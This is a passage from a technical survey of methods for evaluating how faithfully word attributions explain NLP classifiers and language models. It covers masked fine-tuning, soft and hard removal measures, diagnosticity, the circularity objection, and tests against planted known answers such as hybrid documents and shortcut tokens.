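In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) train the classifier itself this way, so the network they explain is also the one they test. They leave half the examples in each training batch unmasked. For each example in the other half, they draw a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and mask about that share of its tokens, without changing the label. They also keep unmasked and masked copies of the validation set, and select the version of the model that does well on both.

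The recipe resembles Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training, but it covers every masking rate instead of four fixed ones. In tests with RoBERTa on 16 data sets, average performance on whole texts was no lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa failed to learn two of the bAbI tasks in up to three of five runs. Masking every training text in the batch reduced performance and made such failures frequent.

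Madsen and colleagues then checked whether the model now handled masked texts like ordinary input. The simplest check is to mask the whole text. This leaves the model only the text's length to use, so it should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning met this standard, but those with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

For partly masked texts, no one knows how well a model ought to do, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF, which other researchers had developed for images. The test has three steps:

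1. Run the classifier on randomly masked validation texts and record the numbers it computes in its internal layers.
2. Run it on a test text with words masked according to an attribution, and measure how unusual its internal numbers are compared with the recorded ones.
3. Combine these measurements into a p-value, and flag the masked texts as out of distribution if it falls below 0.05.

This goes further than Hase and colleagues did, because removing the words that an attribution picks out may leave stranger text than removing words at random. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently.

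Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test doesn't prove that the texts are in distribution, because a statistical test can't show that there is no difference. On bAbI-2 and a few other data sets, the test flagged fully masked texts even after masked fine-tuning, although performance on them was as good as expected. They discount these failures, attributing them to the small number of nearly empty texts among the recorded ones. That explanation is plausible, but it means that conclusions about the highest masking rates depend on the simpler check of performance.

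### Scores without retraining

The faithfulness test is Recursive ROAR without the retraining. The table shows RACU for the base version of RoBERTa. An unsigned score shows only how strongly a token affects the output, while a signed one also shows whether the token supports the label.

| Method | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
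|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Several scores exceed 100%, the intended maximum. RACU is based on the assumption that a classifier can do no worse than it does on fully masked text. But if a positive review praises the acting and complains about the plot, an evaluator following a signed attribution can mask the praise and leave the complaint. The remaining text then supports the wrong label, so the classifier predicts it and accuracy falls below the fully masked level. RACU therefore cannot be interpreted as a percentage for signed attributions.

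Keeping the sign more than doubles the score of integrated gradients on SST-2, from 45.3 to 105.6. Madsen and colleagues say that papers often omit this detail and that readers may have to look for it in the code.

Leave-one-out and beam search do best, but both closely resemble the test, and beam search looks directly for the masking order that hurts the model most. Madsen and colleagues expected both methods to benefit from a model that can handle masks. Their results support using these methods on such a model, but are weak evidence that gradients describe the model badly.

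It is also hard to tell why these scores are higher than those under Recursive ROAR. Madsen and colleagues suggest that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but the two sets of scores come from different networks, and label leakage may have lowered the Recursive ROAR scores. Running the test on an ordinarily fine-tuned model would not show whether they are right, because they consider the test invalid on a model that has never learned to handle masks.

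Masked fine-tuning is much faster than retraining, at least for short texts. On SST-2, fine-tuning took 1 hour 19 minutes on one GPU, the in-distribution test took nine minutes, and the evaluation took about a minute once the attributions had been computed. For long texts, computing the explanations is the slowest step. On IMDB, leave-one-out took about 25 hours, and beam search was not feasible.

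The main drawback of masked fine-tuning is that someone has to plan for the test before training the model. An auditor who receives a finished classifier can fine-tune it again with masks, but the scores will then apply to the new version. This problem does not arise if the company deploys the version fine-tuned with masks, because that is the model being tested.

A model trained on masked texts may still treat them differently from whole ones. Madsen and colleagues compare their training method to teaching a model two tasks, and a large network could learn partly separate ways of doing them. Hsia and colleagues built an extreme case, a wrapper that behaves differently on incomplete texts. An in-distribution test wouldn't rule out a milder version, because it checks whether masked texts look familiar, and after this training they would.

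### Validity as a condition of faithfulness

In August 2026, a team at the company Guide Labs turned this kind of training into part of the definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions, relative to a chosen set of interventions such as masking a token:

- Agreement: the attribution's scores predict the effects of the interventions to within a stated tolerance.
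- Validity: the model has been trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

They say masked fine-tuning meets the second condition for a classifier's inputs, and they extend the idea to pre-training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore text with any share of its tokens masked, from none to all, so a missing word is a normal input from the start. They score each token by leave-one-out, as the drop in the model's raw score for an output when the mask replaces that token.

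Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests that the training doesn't reduce performance much, although the model also includes other features meant to make it interpretable. They say four interpretability measures improve with scale, but all four concern human-readable concepts inside the model, so they don't show that its word-level scores became more faithful.

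Whether an attribution meets the agreement condition depends heavily on the choice of interventions. Suppose the invented classifier for "a moving superb film" has been trained on masked texts. Masking *moving* or *superb* alone lowers the probability of the positive class by 0.05, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 0.05 and predicts both effects exactly. Adding the scores predicts a drop of 0.10 when both words are masked, but the actual drop is 0.40. With a tolerance of 0.05, the attribution is therefore faithful if the interventions mask single words, but not if they mask pairs.

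Validity is also a demanding condition, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't meet it. By this definition, the removal scores that Chen and colleagues reported for DAttn and BERT in 2021 can't establish that any of the five methods is faithful. An attribution could still describe an ordinary classifier correctly, even if no removal test could confirm it. The 2023 term "faithfulness measurable" fits that situation better, because training on masked text changes what an evaluator can find out about an explanation.

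## Partial masking and generative language models

An attribution gives each word a score, but the measures described so far use only the order of those scores. They can't detect when an attribution ranks the words correctly but gives a minor word almost the same score as the main one. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras propose versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that also depend on the size of the scores. They call these versions soft, because the test masks part of each word, and they call the ordinary versions hard.

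### Masking part of an embedding

The test alters the embeddings, each of which has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. For each number in the embedding $x_i$ of word $i$, it draws a 0 or a 1 at random and multiplies the two:

$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $q_i$ is the probability that a number is kept. Soft sufficiency sets $q_i$ to the word's score $a_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1, so important words stay mostly intact. Soft comprehensiveness sets $q_i$ to $1 - a_i$, so important words are mostly removed.

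Both measures divide by the null difference $\Delta$ of Carton and colleagues, with vectors of zeros as the empty text:

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x'))}{\Delta}$$

$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max(0,\; p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x'))}{\Delta}$$

Higher values are better for both. The evaluator doesn't have to choose how many words to remove. The table shows how many of the 768 numbers are kept on average for an invented attribution of "a moving superb film".

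| Word | Score | Kept for soft sufficiency | Kept for soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *superb* | 0.9 | 691 | 77 |
| *moving* | 0.8 | 614 | 154 |
| *film* | 0.2 | 154 | 614 |
| *a* | 0.1 | 77 | 691 |

Suppose a classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.95 on the whole text and 0.55 on an all-zero input, so $\Delta$ is 0.40. If it gives 0.91 on the text masked for sufficiency, soft sufficiency is $1 - 0.04/0.40 = 0.90$. If it gives 0.63 on the text masked for comprehensiveness, soft comprehensiveness is $0.32/0.40 = 0.80$.

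Zhao and Aletras expect partial masking to produce inputs that are less unusual than those with whole words removed. They compare it to dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. But Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with a dropout rate of 10%, whereas soft sufficiency zeroes 90% of the embedding of a word with a score of 0.1. Partly masked embeddings may therefore be out of distribution as well.

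### Wins and ties against random scores

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard measures by diagnosticity, here the share of cases in which a measure scores a real attribution above a random one for the same text. They tested five attribution methods on BERT-type classifiers for four data sets.

| Measure | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
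| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Hard sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

Choosing between the two attributions at random would give 0.5, so three of the four averages are worse than chance. Ties may be part of the reason, because the formula counts a case only if the real attribution scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss. Ties can occur because the measures treat a rise in probability as a drop of zero. If the classifier's confidence doesn't fall at any cut under either attribution, both get the same score.

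Zhao and Aletras don't discuss ties. If 21% of the pairs were ties and the rest were split evenly, hard comprehensiveness would be 0.394. Ties would have to make up 30% of the pairs to account for the hard sufficiency score in the same way. If there were fewer ties, the hard measures must have scored random attributions above real ones more often than the reverse.

The soft measures mask at random, so they probably produce fewer exact ties, which could explain much of their advantage. If 21% of the pairs were ties under hard comprehensiveness, counting each tie as half a win would raise that measure's diagnosticity to 0.5, only slightly below the soft version's 0.529.

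Zhao and Aletras report that the soft measures did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, but those comparisons use averages of the same results, first by method and then by data set. In the 40 separate comparisons of a method on a data set, the soft version does better in 28, worse in 11 and equally well in one. The soft version's diagnosticity is above 0.5 in only 20 of the 40.

Another problem is that the soft measures can give high scores to an explanation that barely distinguishes between words. In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news report about the American softball team in Athens, integrated gradients gave the words very similar scores. It still got 0.997 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 for soft sufficiency, while random scores got 0.003 and 0.315. The hard measures barely separated integrated gradients from random scores. Zhao and Aletras see this as an advantage of the soft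 measures, since the classifier may have used all the words about equally.

But an attribution that gives every word a score of 1 would do even better. Soft sufficiency would keep the whole text and soft comprehensiveness would remove all of it, so both measures would equal 1, although the attribution doesn't show which words matter. If integrated gradients gave nearly every word a high score, that would explain the results for the softball report.

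### Comparing predictions of the next token

A generative language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It can also classify a text if prompted for a one-word label. The evaluator must then decide which part of the output to compare and which tokens the test may mask.

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft measures to these models. They found that the probability of one particular token was too sensitive, because masking often reduced it almost to zero. They therefore compare the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance:

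$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{w} \left( \sqrt{P(w)} - \sqrt{Q(w)} \right)^2}$$

$P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the probabilities of token $w$ before and after masking. The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Soft comprehensiveness is the distance caused by masking the important tokens, divided by the distance caused by replacing the whole input with zeros. Soft sufficiency is 1 minus the same ratio, computed for the text that keeps the important tokens, with a minimum of 0.

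The Hellinger distance can be large even if the probability of the token of interest stays the same. Suppose a model gives *Tokyo* a probability of 0.64 and *city* 0.36. If masking swaps the two probabilities, the distance is 0.2. If masking instead leaves *Tokyo* at 0.64 but moves the other 0.36 from *city* to *of*, the distance is 0.6. An evaluator explaining a one-word label may therefore prefer to compare only the probabilities of the possible labels.

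The choice of tokens to mask matters too. If the test masks an instruction to answer "Positive" or "Negative", the model may stop producing labels, even if the review is intact. Leaving the instruction unmasked makes the scores of the review's words easier to interpret. When the model generates longer text, the tokens it has already generated also influence the next one. Zhao and Shan treat these tokens as part of the context, so they get scores like any other token.

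Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In one task, the model completed a sentence with a related word, such as *Tokyo* after a mention of Japan, and they scored only that word. In the other two tasks, the model answered questions about stories or continued biographies, and they averaged the scores of every fifth generated token.

Their own attribution method, also called ReAGent, replaces random tokens with RoBERTa's suggestions and raises the scores of those tokens when the predicted word becomes less likely. On the word-completion task, the logarithm of the ratio between its soft comprehensiveness and that of random scores averaged 5.40, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients. If the logarithms are natural, ReAGent scored about 220 times as high as random.

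A ratio that large is suspicious. The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so the random attributions must typically have changed the prediction by less than 0.005. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would set about half of every embedding to zero, which should have a much larger effect. The random scores were probably much smaller and so masked very little.

### Controlling how much text remains

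In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) argue that soft sufficiency comparisons are unfair in general because a method's average score determines how much of the input survives masking. If one method's scores average 0.4 and another's average 0.1, soft sufficiency compares a text with 40% of its tokens to one with 10%, and the first method can win simply because it keeps more of the text.

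Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

$s_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.01 average 0.375. To reach a target of 0.5, we set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which takes the square root of each score and gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. $\pi$ is the expected share of the text that remains when measuring sufficiency, or that is removed when measuring comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random masks for each value, and report the area under the curve.

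The corrected scores still depend on how the original scores were scaled. If we halve 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 and then correct them to an average of 0.5, we get about 0.70, 0.67, 0.36 and 0.27, not the original scores. Both attributions give the words the same relative importance, but the test masks them differently. The correction also can't raise scores of exactly zero, because they stay at zero under any positive power. If an attribution gives 30% of the tokens a score of zero, the test can't keep more than 70% of the text.

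Huang and Chan's formula also draws a single 0 or 1 for each token, so it either zeroes the token's whole embedding or leaves it unchanged. As written, their test uses the scores as probabilities of removing whole tokens and no longer masks parts of embeddings.

### How the rankings changed

Huang and Chan tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral on three classification data sets and two generation tasks. They included their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. The table shows the results for Llama on IMDb film reviews. The corrected figures are areas under a curve, so only the ranking of the methods can be compared with the original figures. Saliency uses plain gradients, DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and value zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token inside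 the network.

| Method | Expected tokens kept, original | Soft sufficiency, original | Soft sufficiency, corrected | Soft comprehensiveness, original | Soft comprehensiveness, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.013 | 0.437 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.412 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.005 | 0.410 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 | 0.006 | 0.404 |
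| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 | 0.006 | 0.399 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.006 | 0.402 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.004 | 0.433 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.420 |

On the original soft sufficiency, random scores came second and value zeroing came last. After the correction, random scores came last of these eight, while attention and value zeroing led. This is good evidence that the amount of remaining text determined much of the original order. The evidence is weaker for comprehensiveness, where random scores had the highest average but an unremarkable result even before the correction.

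The original figures for random scores are also odd. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, masking for sufficiency and masking for comprehensiveness damage the text equally, so the two measures should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.137, which suggests that the scores were on a different scale or that the table contains an error.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average corrected comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead isn't convincing. It scored 0.520 on Mistral, against 0.517 for DeepLIFT, and 0.919 on Llama, against 0.887. The Llama average depends heavily on BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Values above 1 occur when masking changes the prediction more than an input of zeros does. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls to fourth, behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also used these same measures to choose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each data set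 and model.

ReAGent did much worse than in Zhao and Shan's tests. On Llama, its average corrected comprehensiveness was 0.761, below the 0.779 for random scores. The main reason may be the limit of 32 rounds of replacements that Huang and Chan set to save time, rather than the correction. ReAGent had needed between 108 and 364 rounds on average in the earlier study.

Rankings also changed when Huang and Chan ran a second version of the test that reused the attention weights from the whole text. A transformer normally computes new weights for the masked text, so masking one token can change how much the model uses the others. With the weights fixed, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine methods on Llama's average comprehensiveness but stayed first on Mistral's. The ordinary test is closer to how the model would process an incomplete text, while the fixed-weight test isolates what each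 token contributes under the original weights.

### Whether hard and soft measures agree

In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) studied how rewriting texts for privacy affects explanations. They computed hard and soft measures for the same classifiers, so they could have checked whether the two kinds agree, but they published only a composite score. To calculate it, they rescaled all four measures to between 0 and 1, averaged them and combined the result with the classifier's F1. Like the averages that Atanasova and colleagues calculated, this score doesn't show whether the measures disagree.

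The composite also subtracts soft sufficiency from 1, which treats lower values as better. That is correct when sufficiency is a plain drop in probability, but in Zhao and Aletras's formula higher values are better. If Dhaini and colleagues used that formula unchanged, their composite gives lower scores to attributions with better soft sufficiency.

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also uses both kinds of measure. It reports scores relative to random attributions, with values above 1 meaning better than random. This comparison doesn't correct for the amount of remaining text unless the random attributions have the same average as the real ones.

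Huang and Chan also ran a hard deletion test, which allows a more direct comparison. They removed 5% of the tokens at a time, most important first, and recorded how often the label changed. For Llama on IMDb, value zeroing, attention and Grad-ELLM did best on this test. The same three did best on corrected soft comprehensiveness, whereas value zeroing and attention had ranked last on the original version. In this case, the correction brought the soft measure closer to the hard one.

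With Mistral on SST-2, attention and value zeroing ranked first and second of nine methods in the deletion test but eighth and ninth on corrected soft comprehensiveness, where random scores ranked first. A measure that ranks random scores first can't be used to choose an explanation method for that model and data set, even if it controls for how much text remains.

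## Checking the measures against known answers

Measures of faithfulness also need testing, because two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanations. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) trained a convolutional network on film reviews and used four methods to explain its prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked the explanations once by sufficiency and once by the fraction of words an evaluator has to remove to change the predicted label.

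| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by fraction removed before a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Plain gradients | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

The measures disagree on five of the six pairs of methods. The sentence has only nine words, so four of the five cuts used for sufficiency keep at most two words. The other measure may go much further down the ranking. This difference may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show which measure to trust.

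### Diagnosticity

To compare measures, Chan and colleagues define the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the measure $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Diagnosticity is therefore the probability that $F$ gives the better score to the more faithful explanation.

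Estimating it requires pairs with a known right answer. Chan and colleagues assume that an attribution method's scores are more faithful than random ones, because the method uses the classifier's behaviour. For each pair, they drew a text at random, explained it with one of six variants of the four methods, and gave every token a random score for comparison. They made 8,000 pairs for each classifier and data set. The table shows the averages over two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB, and AG News, a set of news articles.

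| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Fraction removed before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Flip after removing the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

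Monotonicity checks whether the predicted class's probability rises as words are returned to the text, starting with the least important. The measure below it correlates each word's score with the effect of removing that word. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do best on average and need only five runs. Monotonicity does nearly as well, and beats both on SST with either classifier, but it needs one run per token.

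The 8.1% for single-word flips is low mostly because of ties. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so the real and the random explanation usually get the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. In Zhou and Shah's *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), removing LIME's top word flipped 25.5% of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier's predictions, and removing a random word flipped 3.4%. If the two kinds of flip are independent, LIME scores higher than the random explanation in 25% of comparisons, lower in 3%, and the same in the rest. The measure's diagnosticity for LIME would be only 25%, although LIME scores higher in nine out of ten comparisons that aren't ties. Serrano and Smith avoided this problem by counting only texts in which exactly one of two erasures flipped the decision.

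Ties may also explain why Zhao and Aletras later found an average diagnosticity of only 39.4% for comprehensiveness. Their version of comprehensiveness treats any rise in probability as zero, which can create ties, while Chan and colleagues keep negative values. The two studies also used different attribution methods and partly different data. Anyone who reports diagnosticity should give the shares of wins, losses and ties separately.

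### A low bar

The assumption that a method beats random scores won't hold for every text. Chan and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as the highest probability that the assumption is wrong for a pair, and prove that their estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true diagnosticity. But they only presume that $\varepsilon$ is small. If it were 0.20, the true diagnosticity of comprehensiveness on BERT could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Two of their six variants average gradients over the embedding, and Atanasova and colleagues found that averaging made gradient × input slightly worse than random on e-SNLI.

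A measure can also score real explanations above random ones without measuring faithfulness. Suppose a measure counts how many of the top-ranked words appear in a sentiment dictionary, without using the classifier. On film reviews, most attribution methods rank words such as *awful* and *superb* highly, so this measure would have high diagnosticity even though it measures plausibility. High diagnosticity also doesn't show that a measure can be used to choose between LIME and integrated gradients, which is what evaluators usually want it for.

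The test also gives removal measures an advantage, since LIME and leave-one-out work by removing words. If a review has 20 words and the evaluator rounds up, the 1% and 5% cuts of comprehensiveness each remove one word. The top word in a leave-one-out ranking is the one whose removal lowers the probability most, so at these cuts a random ranking can tie with leave-one-out but never beat it. Chan and colleagues pool all six variants in their results. Separate figures for the gradient-based variants would show how much of the diagnosticity comes from this overlap.

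### The circularity objection

Zhou and Shah take the overlap to its logical end. For any measure $m$, they define the explanation of a text $x$ as the attribution that scores best on it:

$$e^* = \arg\max_e \; m(x, e)$$

They call this solving the measure. Leave-one-out already solves two measures, the single-word flip and the rank correlation between scores and the effects of single removals. (For flips, their argument is only certain to hold with two labels. With three, the word that lowers the predicted class's probability most may spread the loss over both other labels, while another word moves less probability but gives it all to one rival and flips the prediction.)

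For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they use a beam search that keeps 100 partial rankings, much like the one Edin and colleagues later used to find the limits of AOPC. On the RoBERTa classifier, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best of the existing methods. It took 4.4 seconds per text, compared with 4.8 for LIME. A search that kept only one partial ranking took 0.4 seconds and still scored better than LIME on both measures.

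If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, there seems to be no reason to use LIME. Zhou and Shah accept this and recommend the beam search instead. They also point out that any attribution method can itself serve as a measure. An evaluator could score explanations by how close they are to LIME's, and LIME would always score best, but nobody would accept that as evidence for LIME.

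Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, think removal tests have the same flaw. When AOPC deletes a single word, it is the same calculation as leave-one-out, so they argue that the test measures how similar an attribution method is to leave-one-out and can't establish faithfulness. They compared leave-one-out with input marginalization and HEDGE on a BERT sentiment classifier. Input marginalization, by Kim and colleagues, averages over replacements predicted by BERT. HEDGE, a hierarchical method by Chen, Zheng and Ji, scores a group of words by replacing all the other words with padding. Higher is better in every column.

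| Method | AOPC, deleting important words | AOPC, replacing important words with BERT's suggestions | AOPC, padding unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalization | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. The first two columns differ only in how the evaluator removes words, yet the top-scoring method changes between them. The last column is weaker evidence because the evaluator also removes different words. It keeps the important ones, as in a sufficiency test, and methods can rank differently on sufficiency for reasons unrelated to padding.

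A defender of removal tests can reply that they measure the classifier's own behavior, such as a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.40 when three words are removed, while closeness to LIME only measures agreement with LIME. Whether a high removal score is enough to show that an explanation is faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. Under some definitions, including the one Guide Labs gave in 2026, a faithful explanation predicts what happens when words are removed. Searching for the best removal score is then legitimate, provided the classifier has learned to handle texts with missing words. If a faithful explanation must identify what the classifier used when the text was whole, a high removal score needs support from another kind of evidence.

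Zhou and Shah checked whether their search had merely exploited the two measures it optimised. On a third measure, the share of words that must be removed to flip the label, the search scored 25.2%, lower than any other method. They also added random noise to the rankings, in case the search had found words that mattered only in one particular incomplete sentence. With noise, the search's scores fell slightly faster than those of the other methods on two measures but remained competitive. These checks make it less likely that the search relied on quirks of one formula. But every measure they used removes or restores words, so the results can't rule out problems with removal itself.

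Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, accept the circularity objection and propose a test that doesn't score explanations by removing words. They alter a text slightly until the classifier changes its label, then check that the explanation changes too. They call this a necessary condition for faithfulness, but a faithful explanation could fail it. If swapping one decisive word flips the label, the remaining words may keep the same order of importance. Random scores would usually change a lot and so look sensitive.

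The most promising way to address circularity is to test explanations against information that the explanation method doesn't have. When researchers measure a classifier's accuracy, they compare its predictions with labels it wasn't given. Removal tests have no such hidden answer, because the explanation method can run the classifier on the same altered texts that the evaluator uses. Researchers can create one by building a known answer into the texts or the training data.

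### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, created test cases with known answers by mixing texts. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences, and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a classifier labels a hybrid of newsgroup posts as electronics, the most important word should come from a sentence that was originally in an electronics post. The explanation method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from such a sentence.

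They tested a convolutional network and four kinds of recurrent network, which process a text in order, on Yelp reviews and on posts from 20 newsgroups. In a second test, the network had to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. The word ranked highest should be the verb's subject. This test used about 1.4 million unaltered sentences for which the network's prediction was correct. The table shows the share of hits.

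| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Verb number, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
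| Random | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Poerner and colleagues introduced LIMSSE, a version of LIME that runs the classifier on stretches of one to six words. It did best overall on the hybrid documents, which consist of short, self-contained pieces of evidence. On verb number it was barely better than always choosing the word just before the verb, which scored 0.66. The subject can be many words from the verb, so a six-word stretch may not include both. How methods rank against a planted answer therefore also depends on where the evidence lies.

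LIMSSE scores ten points higher on Yelp than on the newsgroups, but random choice succeeds 70% of the time on Yelp because there are only two labels. On both datasets, LIMSSE closes a little over three-quarters of the gap between random choice and a perfect score.

Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are imperfect. A positive review may contain a negative sentence, which a classifier could sensibly count as evidence for the negative label. They think the test is still good enough to compare methods, because such exceptions should affect all of them. The test is probably good enough for large differences, such as those between LIMSSE and the gradient norm.

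Testing an explanation against the hidden answer is different from testing its plausibility. Poerner and colleagues also compared explanations with words that people had marked as relevant. In one electronics post, an explanation highlighted the surname *Kolstad*, which the human annotator had not marked. The name appears 13 times in the newsgroups data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so the classifier had probably learned to use it. This explanation would be scored as wrong against the human markings, but as right in a hybrid document if the sentence came from an electronics post.

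In earlier deletion tests by Arras and colleagues, layer-wise relevance propagation also outperformed the gradient norm on the newsgroups data. But when Ancona and colleagues tested an LSTM, occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients outperformed layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Ancona and colleagues treated the LSTM's internal gates differently for the latter two methods, which may explain the conflict without any fault in the deletion tests.

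### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues put known shortcuts into the training data to test whether attributions can expose them. Other researchers had found that real classifiers learn shortcuts. BERT models trained on IMDB, for example, largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens that determine the label in one of three ways:

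- Single token: one token means negative and another means positive.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They inserted the tokens at random positions in copies of real texts, relabelled the copies accordingly, and added them to the original data, making each data set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be enough to predict the label.

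They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, BERT and an LSTM were at least 99.7% accurate. The same networks trained only on the original data were right half the time, so the other words did not help them predict the labels. The table shows each method's precision on the SST-2 film reviews, meaning the share of shortcut tokens that the method ranked in the top one or two places.

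| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The L2 norm of the gradient was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Methods that found single-token shortcuts did not always find two-token ones, and all four methods would have looked good on the LSTM in a test that planted only single words.

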